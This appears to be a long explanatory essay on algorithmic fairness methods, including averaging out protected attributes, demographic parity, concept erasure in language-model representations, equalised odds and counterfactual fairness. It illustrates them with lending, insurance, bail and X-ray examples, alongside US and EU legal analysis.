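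The averaged-out prices cover only 110.8 of the 112 claims. The lender had no shortfall, because its neighbourhood effect was the same for both groups. Here, smoking adds 2.7 claims per 100 women but 0.7 per 100 men, and most smokers are women, so a price based on the overall mix of men and women charges smokers too little. Lindholm and colleagues correct the shortfall by raising the weight on women from 44.8 percent, their actual share of customers, to 48.3 percent. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) describes the actual shares as the most natural choice, but allows other weights for reasons such as this.

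The formula doesn't favour disadvantaged groups. If the labels for men and women in the table were swapped, averaging would lower men's share of the cost by the same amount. Lindholm and colleagues say that their adjustment does not try to correct for past or present injustice.

The same researchers later applied the method to real car insurance data. They found that standard pricing models would charge young members of one ethnic minority more than they would pay if ethnicity had no influence on prices, according to Bayes Business School's *Insurers and regulators must stamp out discrimination in insurance pricing*. Other researchers have since developed related methods. For example, *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) presents one for several protected attributes at once.

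### Forecasts that don't match default rates

In neighbourhood 1, 18 percent of borrowers default, but the averaged-out forecast is 15 percent, so a lender could reasonably object that it is too low.

The 15 percent figure estimates how many people would default there if the two groups were equally common in every neighbourhood and everyone's risk stayed the same, rather than how many actually will. The missing 3 points are the part of the proxy effect the lender set out to remove. The lender can calculate the forecast without causal assumptions, but whether changing the mix of residents would really leave everyone's risk the same depends on them.

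This reply doesn't protect the lender from its competitors. A rival with a blind model could price loans in neighbourhood 0 for a 7 percent risk, while this lender prices them for 10 percent. If everyone there switched, the lender would be left with the 500 borrowers in neighbourhood 1, whose loans are priced for 75 defaults when 90 would occur. Economists call this adverse selection. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) lists it among the problems that still need study. A single lender can't prevent the switching, but a regulator could by requiring every lender to average out the attribute.

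In the easy case described earlier, where the attribute adds nothing to the forecast, the conflict disappears because averaging it out changes nothing.

### Collecting the attribute

A lender can't average out a protected attribute it hasn't recorded. Yang and Dobbie point out that Regulation B generally forbids American lenders to ask for an applicant's race or sex. Customers may not want to disclose this information anyway.

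However, the lender needs the attribute only for past borrowers in its training data, not for new applicants, and it might need it for only a large enough sample of those borrowers. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) adapts the method to attributes that have been altered to protect privacy.

Guessing race from surnames and addresses, as many American lenders do for other purposes, is a poor substitute for knowing it. If the lender guessed each borrower's group from the neighbourhood alone, the guess and the neighbourhood would be identical columns, and the model could not divide the 11 points between them. Better guesses reduce this problem, but some of the proxy effect will usually remain.

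### Combinations with little data

The formula requires a risk estimate for every combination of group and features, including very rare ones. The insurance example has only 24 male smokers, but their claim rate gets 55 percent of the weight in the averaged-out price for all smokers. If one more of them had made a claim, that price would rise from 20.0 to 22.3 claims per 100 policies, while the blind price would rise only from 22.9 to 23.6.

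Some combinations of group and neighbourhood may not occur at all. For example, everyone in group 0 might live in neighbourhood 0 and everyone in group 1 in neighbourhood 1, with default rates of 5 and 20 percent. A model could then fit the data perfectly by attributing the 15-point difference entirely to the neighbourhood or entirely to the group, and the lender couldn't tell from its records which was right. Averaging out the group would leave forecasts of 5 and 20 percent in the first case, but would make both forecasts 12.5 percent in the second.

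A lender can get more data on rare combinations, or assume that each feature has the same effect in both groups. Yang and Dobbie's main model makes that assumption, so it can use everyone's data to estimate one weight per feature. The New York results for age suggest that the assumption can be quite wrong. Anyone who averages out an attribute should therefore check how many people are in each combination and how much the price depends on the combinations with the fewest people.

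### Flexible models

In a linear model, the lender can see the attribute's weight and remove it. In a neural network or a large collection of decision trees, the attribute's influence may be mixed with that of other features.

Suppose the lender's data include a feature that always equals the borrower's group. A model can put all 10 points of the group effect on A, all 10 on the copy, or 5 on each, and its forecasts on the training data will be the same. Averaging out A then removes all, none, or half of the effect, respectively. An exact copy is an extreme case, but thousands of features together can come close to one, as happened with gender in Facebook's ad audiences. The method is therefore least reliable when the other features are strong proxies for the group.

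Ghili and colleagues prove that their version works for models they call separable. A separable model first combines the other features into a single number, in the same way for both groups, and then computes the forecast from that number and the attribute. Logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, is separable, but many flexible models aren't. A lender can choose a separable model, but will lose some accuracy if the groups differ in how features affect risk.

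When a feature's effect differs between groups, there may be no good way to rank people without using the attribute. In New York, a property charge raised the predicted risk of missing court by 2.6 points among white defendants but lowered it by 1.3 points in the whole sample, so it presumably lowered the risk among Black defendants. A single rule for everyone can't give a property charge the right sign for both groups. The averaged-out model is effectively a compromise based on each group's size.

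### Using race in training under American law

The Equal Protection Clause of the US Constitution limits how governments, including courts, may use race. Under the usual interpretation, a government that classifies people by race must show that the classification serves a compelling purpose and is narrowly tailored to it, a test called strict scrutiny. Yang and Dobbie say most lawyers conclude that a risk tool shouldn't use race at all, but they disagree with this conclusion for three reasons.

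1. The clause protects individuals from being treated differently because of their race. An averaged-out model gives two defendants the same score if they differ only in race, so strict scrutiny should not apply.
2. If a court applied strict scrutiny anyway, the model should pass. Removing proxy effects and historical bias is a compelling purpose, and the method is narrowly tailored to it.
3. Some scholars think the clause is mainly about preventing the subordination of disadvantaged groups, not about classification. On that view, a use of race that prevents harm to such a group is permissible.

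The first reason is the most persuasive, because the court never needs to know a new defendant's race. But the weights in the model still depend on the race of past defendants. Prince and Schwarcz argue that the process discriminates by group membership, even though it is meant to spare people the effects of discrimination.

Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, expect courts to treat many fairness methods as "algorithmic affirmative action". They note that university admissions cases increasingly require individual consideration and forbid numerical weights for race, whatever the purpose. An averaged-out model is less open to this criticism than one with a separate cutoff for each race, because no applicant gains or loses points for their own race. Yang and Dobbie doubt that separate cutoffs would be legal, citing *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the Supreme Court ruled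 against a city that had thrown out the results of a promotion exam because no Black firefighters would have qualified.

In June 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Those universities gave some applicants an advantage because of their own race, so the decision doesn't settle whether a government may use race only to estimate a model's weights. But it weakens Yang and Dobbie's second reason, because the Court recognised very few compelling purposes for classifying people by race, such as remedying specific, identified violations of the law. A general concern about historical bias in data probably isn't one of them.

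The decision also matters outside government. Hellman's *Diversity by Facially Neutral Means* explains that the Court treated the ban on race discrimination in Title VI of the Civil Rights Act as equivalent to the constitutional rule. Title VI covers organisations that receive federal funds, including private universities.

An averaged-out model could be useful evidence in a lawsuit. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* suggests that people who challenge an algorithm should be responsible for producing a less discriminatory alternative, provided they can get data to test it. They could average out race in the defendant's model and measure how much the results changed.

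For most American lenders, though, the immediate obstacle is Regulation B's limit on collecting the data. Yang and Dobbie argue that policymakers would have to relax such limits before lenders could use their methods.

### Using sensitive data under EU law

An insurer that averages out gender complies with the rule that followed the Test-Achats case, at least in its final prices, because a man and a woman with otherwise identical files pay the same. Averaging out ethnicity is harder, because EU data protection law forbids organisations to process data on ethnic origin, religion or health unless an exception applies.

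The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, creates such an exception for providers of high-risk AI systems. It requires them to examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, although Ceccon and colleagues point out that it leaves open how. It lets them process sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data, keep it from other organisations, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them.

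The high-risk category in the 2024 text includes credit scoring and life and health insurance pricing, but not car insurance pricing. A lender that trains on ethnicity in order to remove its proxy effect can reasonably claim to be correcting bias. But it has to delete the data afterwards, so it may need to collect the data again, and justify doing so, each time it retrains the model.

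## Making scores carry no information about the attribute

Averaging out the attribute stops the lender from scoring applicants by their group, but each forecast still reveals the applicant's neighbourhood. Someone who sees only the forecast can therefore guess the applicant's group correctly 80 percent of the time. The same is true of the blind model's forecasts.

The strictest statistical reading of "ignore" rules this out. It requires independence, which means that scores have the same distribution in every group:

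P(score = s | A=0) = P(score = s | A=1), for every score s

Researchers also call this demographic parity or statistical parity. A score independent of the attribute passes the 80% rule because any cutoff approves the same share of each group.

If the lender knows only the neighbourhood, independence requires it to give everyone the same score. Any score it gives to neighbourhood 1 goes to 80 percent of group 1 and 20 percent of group 0, so the two groups can have the same distribution of scores only if neighbourhood 0 gets that score too. The most accurate single score is the overall default rate, 12.5 percent. Adding random noise doesn't help, because the noisy scores would also need to have the same distribution in both neighbourhoods.

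### Ranking people within their own group

A lender that can see each applicant's group can do a little better. It ranks each group from safest to riskiest and gives the same score to people at the same rank. According to Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, earlier researchers proved that the most accurate independent score comes from averaging the groups' risks at each rank, weighted by group size. For the lender, that gives:

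| Rank within the group | Risk in group 0 | Risk in group 1 | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safest fifth | 5% | 15% | 10% |
| Middle three fifths | 5% | 20% | 12.5% |
| Riskiest fifth | 10% | 20% | 15% |

Both groups now have the same scores in the same proportions. The lender has to break ties at random, since 400 members of group 0 have a 5 percent risk and only 100 of them can be in the safest fifth. Nobody gets a higher score than a riskier member of their own group, but the ranking can be backwards between groups. A member of group 0 with a 10 percent risk gets a score of 15 percent, while a member of group 1 with a 15 percent risk gets a score of 10 percent.

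The same applies to yes-or-no decisions. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, show that the most accurate way to approve equal shares of two groups is to estimate everyone's risk from all the data, including the attribute, and then use a separate cutoff for each group. Making scores independent of group membership in this way is hard to describe as ignoring the group, because the lender has to look up every applicant's group and treat otherwise identical applicants differently.

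Many researchers have tried to avoid this by using the attribute only in training. The averaged-out model also uses it only in training, but their models aim for equal approval rates. Lipton and colleagues show that such a model equalises the rates by using other features as stand-ins for the attribute. They invented a hiring dataset in which past employers looked only at work experience, and women averaged 5 years of it against 11 for men. The data also included hair length, which had nothing to do with the job. A model trained to hire men and women at similar rates, without using anyone's sex when making decisions, favoured long hair. It rejected some short-haired women whom an ordinary model would have hired, and hired some long-haired men whom that model would have rejected.

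If the remaining features reveal the attribute completely, a powerful enough model of this kind is equivalent to one with a separate cutoff for each group. If they reveal it only partly, the benefit goes to people who look typical of their group. Employers also have a perverse incentive to collect more proxies, since a feature that predicts only sex makes the equal-rates model more accurate.

Generali Lince and colleagues describe the same thing for numerical forecasts. When a model isn't given the attribute, the best forecast that is independent of it depends on how strongly an applicant's features suggest one group or the other. Guessing each applicant's group and then correcting the forecast as if the guess were right generally fails to achieve independence.

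Because exact independence can make forecasts much worse, they also study partial versions. The model minimises

(average squared change to the forecasts) + λ × (difference between the groups' scores)

A larger λ brings the groups' forecasts closer together, but how they change also depends on how the difference between the groups is measured. With one measure, everyone's forecast moves part of the way, while with another, some people's forecasts are fully matched and the rest stay the same. Choosing between them is an ethical decision about who should bear the adjustment, although it looks like a technical setting in the code.

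### How much error independence forces

Better data would not remove the cost of independence. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that if yes-or-no predictions are independent of the group, then

(error rate in group 0) + (error rate in group 1) ≥ difference in base rates

Suppose the lender predicts default for the same share r of each group. In group 0, 6 percent of people default, so the lender's error rate is at least the difference between r and 6 percent. In group 1, 19 percent default, so the error rate is at least the difference between r and 19 percent. Whatever r is, these two differences add up to at least 13 percentage points, so at least one group must have an error rate of 6.5 percent or more.

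This holds even for a lender that knows exactly who will default. If it predicts default for 10 percent of each group, it must wrongly predict default for 4 percent of group 0 and repayment for 9 percent of group 1. The bound matters more as prediction improves. With the weak data in the example, it makes no difference, because the lender's most accurate prediction is that everyone will repay. That prediction is already independent of the group, and its error rates are 6 percent for group 0 and 19 percent for group 1.

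It also counts both groups equally, whatever their size, so the overall error rate can be low even when the error rate in a small group is high. Suppose group 1 made up only 2 percent of borrowers and the lender, again knowing who will default, predicted default for 6 percent of each group. The lender would make no mistakes in group 0 and misclassify 13 percent of group 1, but its overall error rate would be about a quarter of one percent.

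When the base rates are equal, the bound is zero. Independence is then compatible with perfect prediction.

### Training a network against an adversary

A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called a representation, and computes its answer from that list. If the representation contains no information about the attribute, nothing computed from it can either. Many researchers therefore try to make the representation independent of the attribute, which also lets other people reuse it for new tasks without removing that information again.

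One common method is adversarial training. The main network learns its task, such as predicting default, while a second network, the adversary, learns to predict the attribute from the main network's representation alone. Training rewards the main network for predicting default well and penalises it when the adversary predicts the attribute correctly, so the representation gradually changes to make the attribute harder to predict. If training succeeds, the adversary does no better than chance.

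The adversary's failure doesn't prove that the information is gone. Zhao and Gordon point out that an adversary of limited power can guarantee only approximate independence. A different model, trained afterwards on the finished representation, may still recover the attribute. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) compared several earlier methods, including an adversarial one, on three text datasets, using language models further trained for the task. Even with the best of these methods, a new classifier could predict race or gender 12 to 14 percentage points more accurately than chance.

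### LEACE and linear readers

Concept erasure usually edits a finished representation. Its best-understood method is LEACE (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023), which is designed to prevent linear readers from recovering the attribute. A linear reader is a model that multiplies each number in the representation by a weight and adds up the results.

Their main theorem is that a linear model can't predict the attribute better than a constant guess if, and only if, every group has the same average representation. This holds for all the standard convex measures of error, including the one used to train logistic regression. If the averages are equal, setting all the model's weights to zero minimizes its error.

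So LEACE only has to make the averages equal, and it does this with the smallest possible change to the data, measured by average squared distance. The formula is

new x = x − W⁺PW(x − average x)

W rescales the representation so that it varies equally in every direction. P keeps only the part that lies along the direction in which the groups' averages differ, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. The formula then subtracts the result from the original representation. With two groups, this removes one direction out of the 768 in the language model BERT's representation.

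Belrose and colleagues tried this on BERT's representations of short online biographies, erasing gender and then predicting each person's profession. After the erasure, logistic regression could predict gender no better than chance, while accuracy on professions fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 percent. The gap between genders in how often the classifier recognised a profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they retrained the profession classifier on the edited representations, its accuracy rose to 78.1 percent and the gap went back up to 0.158.

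The guarantee also doesn't cover nonlinear classifiers. In the earlier example of renting and car ownership, neither feature alone reveals a borrower's group, but the two together do. LEACE would change nothing because the groups' averages are already equal, and a nonlinear classifier could still identify everyone's group by checking whether the two answers match.

Belrose and colleagues suspect that no general method can prevent every nonlinear model from recovering the attribute without damaging the data, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, the attribute could be encrypted in the data, and finding it to remove it would be as hard as breaking the encryption. They also wonder whether a network trained under a linear restriction would learn to store the attribute nonlinearly.

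### What nonlinear erasure achieves

A nonlinear model can use any difference between the groups' distributions to recover the attribute, so preventing this requires matching the distributions in full. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) search for a set of directions in which the groups' distributions match and discard the rest. The user chooses how many directions to keep. Keeping fewer hides the attribute better but loses more of the other information. They described nonlinear erasure as still largely an open problem.

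Two methods from 2026 have made considerable progress. One is Obliviator, by Akbari and colleagues, which reduces a measure of statistical dependence that reaches zero only when the representation and the attribute are fully independent. It works in many small steps, each designed to preserve information about the task as well. After Obliviator was applied, the best of several nonlinear classifiers predicted the attribute at about chance level on every dataset they tested.

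Hiding gender in the biographies noticeably reduced accuracy in predicting professions when the representations came from BERT. The loss was mild with representations from a newer model, DeepSeek, and with the profession labels available during erasure. Akbari and colleagues conclude that the trade-off depends partly on how a particular model's representations mix gender with profession, and not only on how the two are related in the world.

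The accuracy lost to erasure also depends on how strongly the attribute is related to the label in the data. In a set of tweets labelled by mood and by dialect, a stand-in for race, they varied how unevenly the two dialects were spread across happy and sad tweets. Erasure reduced accuracy more when the split was more uneven. They attribute this to a skewed sample giving a biased estimate of the dependence. Zhao and Gordon's bound suggests a simpler reason. If 80 percent of happy tweets and 20 percent of sad ones are in one dialect, and there are equally many of each mood, the base rates of happy tweets in the two dialects differ by 60 points. A method that makes predictions independent of dialect within that sample has to make many mistakes there.

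*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) uses a different design, a conditional autoencoder. An encoder compresses the representation, and a decoder tries to rebuild the original from the compressed version and the person's gender. Since the decoder already has the gender, the compressed version doesn't need to contain it, and training penalizes any gender information that remains there. The compressed version must keep everything else for the decoder to rebuild the original.

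On BERT's biographies, they compared the methods at a point where a classifier could guess gender only about 56 percent of the time, roughly chance:

| Method | Accuracy on professions |
| --- | --- |
| Conditional autoencoder | about 74% |
| Obliviator, with profession labels | about 61% |
| Obliviator, without profession labels | about 56% |

The autoencoder did this without using any profession labels. It also did better on representations from three other language models, although the LLaMA comparison was made when gender could still be predicted with 63 percent accuracy, which is above chance.

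Simai and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained autoencoder would remove the attribute and nothing else. The proof assumes that everything else in the data is independent of the attribute, which largely avoids the problem of correlated features. The assumption is false for the biographies, because some professions employ mostly women and others mostly men. Simulations suggest that small violations of the assumption do little harm. But if gender and profession are correlated, no method can preserve all the information about a person's profession without revealing something about their gender.

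### Hidden overall, visible among similar cases

Even successful erasure can leave the attribute visible among people who are alike in the way that matters for the task. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that this is unavoidable. When the attribute and the task label are associated, a representation cannot do all three of the following:

1. keep information about the task that a linear reader can use;
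2. hide the attribute from linear readers across the whole population;
3. hide the attribute from linear readers among cases with the same task label.

For example, suppose the lender's score averages 20 among people who will default and 10 among people who will repay, in both groups. It satisfies the first and third conditions. The average score is 10.6 in group 0, where 6 percent default, and 11.9 in group 1, where 19 percent default. This 1.3-point gap is the 13-percentage-point difference in default rates multiplied by the 10-point difference between defaulters and repayers, and a linear reader can use it to help guess the group.

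The lender could remove the gap by subtracting 1.3 from every score in group 1. The group averages would then be equal, but people in group 1 who will repay would score lower on average than people in group 0 who will repay. Scores would then carry information about group membership among people with the same outcome. The lender can satisfy both the second and third conditions only if its scores stop distinguishing defaulters from repayers.

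He and colleagues illustrate this with points on a plane, which we can label with the lender's groups. Defaulters are on the right and repayers on the left. Within each of these clusters, members of group 1 are a little higher than members of group 0. Because defaulters are more often in group 1, the average member of group 1 is both higher and further to the right. LEACE removes the diagonal direction that separates the two group averages, which leaves the points on a single line. The groups have equal averages on that line, but within each cluster the members of group 1 are still on the same side of the members of group 0. Defaulters from group 1 overlap with repayers from group 0.

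The alternative is to remove only the vertical direction. This keeps defaulters and repayers apart and leaves the outcome as the only clue to a person's group. Task-conditional LEACE, a method by He and colleagues, applies this idea by equalising the groups' averages separately for each task label.

A second part of their theorem covers nonlinear predictors. If a representation is fully independent of the attribute but still contains information about a task associated with the attribute, then some predictor can detect the attribute among cases with the same task label. Obliviator would have the same problem if it worked perfectly.

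### Chest tubes and celebrity faces

He and colleagues tested the theorem on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. They imagined a hospital that shares representations of its X-rays so that others can detect collapsed lungs, but doesn't want to reveal which patients have a chest tube, a common treatment for the condition. About 88 percent of images with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11 percent of images without a tube.

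The table gives AUCs for representations from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays.

| Task | No erasure | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detect a collapsed lung, linear reader | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Detect a collapsed lung, nonlinear reader | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Guess who has a tube, all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Guess who has a tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

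After ordinary LEACE, the representation still revealed a lot about who had a tube among patients with the same diagnosis, but the usual checks would have reassured the hospital. A linear reader tested on the data used to fit the method scored exactly 0.5, as the theory guarantees. The best guesses about all patients scored 0.804, below the 0.886 achievable from the diagnosis alone.

LEACE also made it much harder for a linear classifier to detect collapsed lungs, especially in patients who had already been treated with a tube. The task-conditional version avoided about three quarters of that loss in detection and, among patients with the same diagnosis, hid the tube about as well as LEACE did. It looks worse in the third row only because it preserves the diagnosis, which helps predict whether a patient has a tube.

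Most of what remained in the last row was available only to nonlinear readers, which neither method is designed to block. To isolate the part that the theorem predicts, He and colleagues fitted and tested each method on the same images. Within the two diagnoses, a linear reader scored 0.564 and 0.530 after LEACE, and 0.502 and 0.483 after the task-conditional version. The effect is small, but it appears where the theorem predicts. The evidence is weakest for patients with a tube and no collapsed lung, because there were only 170 such images.

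They repeated the experiment on CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities. They chose 85 pairs of attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones, and treated one attribute in each pair as the task and the other as the attribute to hide. After they applied LEACE, nonlinear classifiers could still predict the hidden attribute among photographs with the same task label, with average AUCs of 0.860 to 0.900 across four image models. For CLIP, one of these models, a linear classifier's AUC averaged 0.579 overall and 0.619 for the third of pairs with the strongest associations.

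The task-conditional method helped mainly with those strongly associated pairs. Over all 85 pairs, its advantage in preserving the task did not pass the statistical test chosen in advance. When task and attribute are barely related, the choice of version makes little difference.

The theorem may also explain why the gap in the biographies came back after retraining. LEACE equalised the average representations of men and women overall, but the gap compares men and women in the same profession, and equal overall averages don't prevent a difference within a profession.

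### Treating people with the same outcome alike

The third condition suggests that the lender could require only that people with the same true outcome get the same distribution of scores, whatever their group, rather than hide the group from everyone who sees a score. This is also conditional independence, but among people who share an outcome instead of a neighbourhood. Researchers call it separation or equalised odds.

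This rule's main attraction is that it allows perfect prediction. A lender that knew who would default could comply by giving every defaulter a score of 100 percent and every repayer a score of zero in both groups. Under independence, the same lender's error rates would have to add up to at least 13 percent.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, apply a version of the rule to bail decisions in New York City. They call an algorithm discriminatory if its average score differs between Black and white defendants who would behave the same way if released. For a linear model, they show that this difference is

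Δ = Γ₁β₁ + Γ₂β₂ + …

where β is the weight the model puts on an input, and Γ is the difference in that input between Black and white defendants with the same behaviour. For example, Black defendants were more likely to have a previous felony conviction than white defendants who would behave the same way, and the model counted such convictions as a sign of risk. Biased policing in the past could produce that pattern.

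Their remedy is to correct the inputs before training the model.

1. Regress each input on race and on the true outcome together. The coefficient on race is Γ.
2. Subtract Γ from that input for every Black defendant.
3. Train the model on the corrected inputs.

The first step has to control for the outcome. Otherwise, the correction would also remove the part of each difference that reflects a real difference in behaviour, which is closer to what LEACE does.

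Courts don't observe the outcome for people they detain. New York assigns judges to cases more or less at random, and some judges release nearly everyone. Arnold and colleagues therefore compare judges with higher and lower release rates to estimate what the outcomes would have been if everyone had been released.

An ordinary model with 12 inputs, none of them race, gave Black defendants risk scores 2.5 percentage points higher than those of white defendants with the same behaviour. Correcting the inputs removed this gap, and the new model's mean squared error was 12.1 percent lower than the ordinary model's. The gain in accuracy came from accounting for detained defendants, which alone reduced the error by about 12.5 percent. Removing the racial gap therefore slightly reduced accuracy, as one would expect, although the paper calls the result a rare "free lunch".

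Their outcome counts both missed court dates and new arrests, and arrests may be biased. They got similar results using only missed court dates.

### The correction applied to the lender

The lender's example shows what can go wrong when the inputs are weak. Among people with the same outcome, the share living in neighbourhood 1 is on average 59 percentage points higher in group 1. The lender therefore subtracts 0.59 from the neighbourhood value of everyone in group 1 and fits a new forecast.

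| Group | Neighbourhood | Risk of default | Corrected neighbourhood | New score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A=0 | Z=0 | 5% | 0 | 11.4% |
| A=0 | Z=1 | 10% | 1 | 16.6% |
| A=1 | Z=0 | 15% | −0.59 | 8.4% |
| A=1 | Z=1 | 20% | 0.41 | 13.6% |

In each neighbourhood, the riskier group now gets the lower score. Both groups average about 12.5 percent, and the scores are nearly as uninformative as under independence, because the neighbourhood barely distinguishes defaulters from repayers once the group is known. With better inputs, the scores could separate the two more sharply, and the groups' averages could move apart to reflect their different default rates.

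The correction also equalises only an overall average. Among defaulters, the new scores still average 13.2 percent in group 0 and 12.7 percent in group 1. A small difference in the opposite direction among the far more numerous repayers cancels this out. Conditional independence would require the whole distribution of scores to match across groups for each outcome.

Calling every such gap discrimination is also debatable. The lender's original four-row table gives everyone their correct risk, yet it counts as heavily discriminatory by this measure. People who go on to default have an average forecast of 6.7 percent in group 0 and 19.2 percent in group 1. The gap arises because the lender can't see who will default and relies on what it knows about each group. Arnold and colleagues defend their definition by arguing that judges who release Black and white defendants with the same potential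 for misconduct at different rates risk breaking anti-discrimination law. That argument is more persuasive for bail than for a lender setting interest rates to cover its losses.

Finally, the correction requires the lender to know each new applicant's group, because it subtracts 0.59 only for members of group 1. Two applicants who differ only in their group would get scores about 3 points apart.

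Arnold and colleagues also describe a version that leaves the inputs alone and chooses weights so that the inputs' effects cancel out. If the attribute isn't one of the inputs, this version needs it only for training. But if a lender's only input is the neighbourhood, no other input can cancel its effect, so the lender would have to set the neighbourhood's weight to zero and give everyone a score of 12.5 percent again.

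## Asking whether the decision would change if the person's group changed

A rejected borrower probably cares less about how scores are distributed across groups than about whether the lender would have approved them if they had belonged to the other group. Under the causal reading of "ignore", a model ignores A if the same person would have received the same score if they had belonged to the other group.

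American courts have asked a similar question. According to Phenomenal World (2019), the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed many of this field's methods, cites *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel* to support a causal theory of discrimination. In that case, the court asked whether the employer would have treated an employee of another race the same way if "everything else had been the same".

It is hard to say what "everything else" covers. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the US Supreme Court had to decide whether an employer that fired a gay man had discriminated by sex. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) describes how the justices disagreed. The majority changed the man's sex but kept his attraction to men, so they compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would not have fired. The dissenters kept his attraction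 to the same sex, so they compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would have fired.

The result of this test for the lender depends on whether the neighbourhood changes along with the group. If only the label in the file changes, the blind model always passes because it doesn't use the label. But 20 percent of group 0 and 80 percent of group 1 live in neighbourhood 1, so if group membership affects where people live, at least 60 percent of borrowers would live in the other neighbourhood if they belonged to the other group. Their blind forecasts would change by 11 points and their averaged-out forecasts by 5. Any score based only on neighbourhood fails this version of the test unless it is the same for everyone. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that the test has no definite meaning until one chooses which imagined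 worlds count.

### Drawing the causes

A causal diagram has a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. The lender's diagram has three arrows:

A → Z, A → Y and Z → Y

To find the effect of A, we imagine setting its value directly and recalculate everything it affects. Moving everyone from group 0 to group 1 raises the average risk of default from 6 to 19 percent, a total effect of 13 points. If everyone's neighbourhood stays the same, the risk rises by 10 points, which is the direct effect. The other 3 points arise because changing the group also changes the neighbourhood.

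The same numbers were used earlier to describe the gap between the groups, but the claim is now stronger because the lender has to assume that group membership causes people to live where they do and that nothing outside the diagram explains the pattern. The 10 points are "direct" only in the sense that no recorded feature accounts for them.

### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, made the rule precise. A score Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for people with any features x and group a,

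P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X=x, A=a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X=x, A=a)

for every score y and every other group a′. U stands for background facts about a person that their group did not cause. The subscript gives the group in which we imagine the person. The right-hand side takes three steps to calculate.

1. Use the person's record to estimate U.
2. Set A to the other group.
3. Recalculate every feature that A influences, and then the score.

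The simplest way to satisfy counterfactual fairness is to use only features that the protected attribute A doesn't influence, but often there are few or none. The alternative is to estimate the unobserved background variables U and base the score on those.

"Counterfactual Fairness" gives the example of an insurer that uses the colour of a car to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do members of one race, who are no more aggressive than anyone else. In the simplest version, a driver's preference for red is X = A + U, where A is race, U is aggressiveness, and only U causes accidents. An insurer that ignores race and prices by X overcharges members of that race. An insurer that trains on both X and A can work out that U = X − A and charge for aggressiveness alone, so its prices are counterfactually fair even though it uses race.

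That insurer would fail the test in which only the label changes, because its price changes if someone edits the recorded race and leaves the car red. The blind insurer passes that test but fails the other one, so the two versions of the causal reading lead to opposite conclusions about both insurers.

Kusner and colleagues also tried the rule on a survey of 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades from race, sex, entrance exam scores and earlier grades. They believed race and sex had biased all the scores and grades, so they could not use any of them directly. One model predicted first-year grades from an estimate of each student's underlying knowledge, which they assumed to be unrelated to race and sex. Its typical error (root mean squared error) was 0.929. A second fair model, which used the part of each student's scores and earlier grades that race and sex did not predict,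 had an error of 0.918. The error was 0.894 for a model that left out only race and sex, and 0.873 for a model that used everything.

The loss of accuracy is modest, but both models are fair only if their assumptions are right. If unequal schooling had left some groups with less knowledge on average, knowledge would be an effect of race, and a score based on it would fail the test.

### Two accounts that fit the same records

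Kusner and colleagues concede that assumptions of this kind are in general unfalsifiable, even with experimental data. The table illustrates the problem with two accounts of where the lender's borrowers would have lived if they had belonged to each group. The most accurate counterfactually fair score for each kind of borrower is the average of the two risks, shown in the last column.

| Account | Share of borrowers | Home and risk in group 0 | Home and risk in group 1 | Fair score |
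| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 20% | Z=0, 5% | Z=0, 15% | 10% |
| First | 60% | Z=0, 5% | Z=1, 20% | 12.5% |
| First | 20% | Z=1, 10% | Z=1, 20% | 15% |
| Second | 80% | Z=0, 5% | Z=1, 20% | 12.5% |
| Second | 20% | Z=1, 10% | Z=0, 15% | 12.5% |

Both accounts put 20 percent of group 0 and 80 percent of group 1 in neighbourhood 1, with the same default rates. Even if an experiment could assign people to groups at random, it would produce these figures under either account. But under the first account, a lender that knew each borrower's kind could give three different scores, while under the second it could do no better than give everyone a score of 12.5 percent.

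The lender got the same three scores as in the first account earlier, by ranking people within their own group. Both methods make scores independent of group, because when nothing in the diagram causes A, a counterfactually fair score must have the same distribution in every group. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, Rosenblatt (2022) further argues that the two rules are basically equivalent, since a trivial change to any algorithm whose scores are independent of group makes it counterfactually fair.

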